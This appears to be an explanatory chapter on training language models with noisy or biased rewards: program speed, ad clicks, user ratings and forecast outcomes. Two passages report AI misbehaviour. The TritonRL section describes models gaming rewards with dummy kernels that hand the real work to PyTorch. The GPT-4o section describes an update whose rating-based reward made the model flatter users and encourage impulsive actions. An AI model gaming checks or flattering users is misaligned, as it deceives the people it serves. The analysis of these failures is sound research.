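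They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. They timed each program only once during training and used the median of three runs during testing.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| Run time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
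| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

The policies trained with RLPF and with the correctness reward solved similar numbers of tasks, but 85% of the RLPF policy's correct programs ran faster than the baseline, compared with 63% of the correctness policy's. A single noisy timing per program was therefore enough to train the policy to write fast programs more often.

The size of the advantage is less certain. When Jing and colleagues removed the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, the share of correct programs fell from 54.6% to 39.9%. A small bonus that only correct programs can earn is unlikely to have such a large effect on correctness, so results may vary considerably between runs. Jing and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove every part of the reward is necessary. On an outside benchmark, for problems that both models solved, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster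 on average than the original model's.

#### Kernels that leave the work to a library

A model can write a correct and fast program without doing what its designers asked. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, in the Triton language. The new kernels were meant to replace the ready-made routines in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. But a model can write a dummy Triton kernel that only copies data, then call PyTorch to do the actual calculation. The output is correct and the timing may be accurate, so more tests or timings wouldn't reveal the problem.

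Woo and colleagues sampled ten programs for each of 100 tasks from two earlier models specialised in Triton, AutoTriton and KernelLLM. Both models broke the rules in this way more often than the general models they came from. AutoTriton had been through reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, but KernelLLM had only learned to imitate examples, so a faulty reward can't explain its increase.

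A program earns a reward in *TritonRL* only if it passes a rule-based check for real Triton kernels and a language model's check that they do the required work. It must then match the PyTorch version's output on five random inputs. The speed reward is the PyTorch version's run time divided by the program's, each averaged over ten runs. Woo and colleagues cap this ratio at 2 so that one unusual timing can't dominate an update. Their model broke the rules much less often than the two earlier models. But the reward also depends on a language model's judgement, which may have its own loopholes.

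### Clicks on advertisements

Many people see the same advertisement, so its click rate averages thousands of separate decisions. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used click rates to train a Meta model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. From past Facebook campaigns they collected pairs of advertisements with the same image, title and target audience but different texts, and labelled the text with the higher click rate as preferred. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to these pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. The policy's reward was therefore a prediction of which text would attract more clicks, not a measurement of clicks. They call their method RLPF, but it is unrelated to Jing and colleagues' method of the same name.

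Chance can reverse a label even with many viewers. Suppose people click on one text 3.1% of the time and on another 3.3% of the time. Counting ties as half, the better text is ahead only about 60% of the time after 1,000 views of each, and about 99% of the time after 100,000 views of each.

Clicks are also a substitute for purchases, which are what most advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier. If one click in 50 leads to a purchase, measuring the purchase rate with the same relative precision as the click rate takes about 50 times as many views. But a text that exaggerates an offer may attract clicks from people who don't buy, and counting more clicks would not correct this bias.

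In a ten-week field experiment that began in February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either the new model or an earlier one trained only to imitate curated advertisements. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

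Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations, but not more advertisements. Facebook's system tends to show the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from. The study reported clicks but not purchases. It also didn't include a policy trained on people's stated preferences, so it can't show whether clicks make a better reward than preference labels.

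The reward model needed some of the same safeguards as in RLHF. Jiang and colleagues kept a KL penalty and added a length penalty because the policy tended to write overly long texts. They trained only on past advertisements and did not feed the results of the model's own texts back into training. Feeding those results back could show whether the policy was exploiting the reward model's mistakes, but a reward corrected this way would still favour clicks over purchases.

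### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable responses.

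ChatGPT users rate answers without OpenAI having to hire labelers, but collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that users share. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 62% of flattering answers and 60% of frank ones. After 100 ratings of each kind, the frank answers would have the higher score almost 40% of the time by chance. After 100,000 of each, the flattering answers would almost certainly score higher, so collecting more ratings would make the reward favour flattery more consistently.

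OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. If users' ratings favour flattery, they can't be used to detect that a policy trained on them has become too flattering. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

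OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company's early assessment was that the ratings and these changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Training a policy with the other changes but without the ratings would show how much harm the ratings did.

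OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be closer to what OpenAI wants to measure, but it takes longer to observe, and one response probably has only a small effect on it. A reward based on it could therefore be less biased but noisier.

### Forecasts of real events

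A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, events given a 70% chance fail to happen about 30% of the time.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model read headlines published before the forecast date and gave a probability p. Its reward was

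−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the true probability is q, the average reward is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), which is highest when p = q. The outcome is noisy, but the reward favours the right forecast on average.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one response gives 0.7 while another gives 0.9.

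| Outcome | Probability | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 |

On a single question, the overconfident forecast gets a higher reward than the accurate one 70% of the time. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the accurate forecasts get the higher total reward about 98% of the time.

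#### How GRPO can turn chance into bias

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can prevent this noise from averaging out. In a group containing just these two responses, subtracting the average gives the 0.9 forecast an advantage of +0.04 if the event happens and −0.16 if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly discourages the overconfident forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two advantages to +1 and −1. The average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages the overconfident forecast even though every outcome was recorded correctly.

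Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general effect for large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the policy train towards a distorted probability for each outcome k:

distorted probability of k ∝ true probability of k / σ_k

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if outcome k occurs. In the example, the two values are 0.7 / 0.04 = 17.5 and 0.3 / 0.16 = 1.9, so training treats the event as if its probability were 90%. The distortion can also make forecasts less confident, depending on how the rewards vary.

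Turtel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, though some responses contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early to prevent extreme forecasts, while removing the division directly addresses one of their causes.

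#### Forecasting results

Turtel and colleagues then added 100,000 automatically generated questions to the training data and penalized gibberish and missing explanations. They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. ReMax is another reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from how often the events happen. Lower is better in both columns.

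| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on noisy outcomes clearly improved the model, but it remained far less accurate than the market. Only the ReMax model beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, and it had the advantage of combining seven forecasts.

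Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news as well as estimate probabilities. It forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome was known, which produced 3,965 training tasks. On a benchmark where many questions had more than two possible outcomes, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Restoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

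Forecasts of the same event on different dates share one outcome, so 3,965 tasks don't average out luck as well as 3,965 separate events would. Sampling more responses per question doesn't help either, because GRPO scores them all against the same outcome. Developers need more events. They can use past questions if the model doesn't already know the answers, or train on live ones and wait for the results. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions and updates the model after the events resolve.

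Repeating old questions to get more data is risky. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once because further passes made the model memorise outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

A developer could also reward forecasts for matching the market price, which is available immediately and varies less than a yes-or-no outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcome and market rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias. In Turtel and colleagues' test, the market was much more accurate than any of the models, so its bias might do a weak forecaster little harm. But a policy that matched the market perfectly would copy its mistakes and could not beat it.
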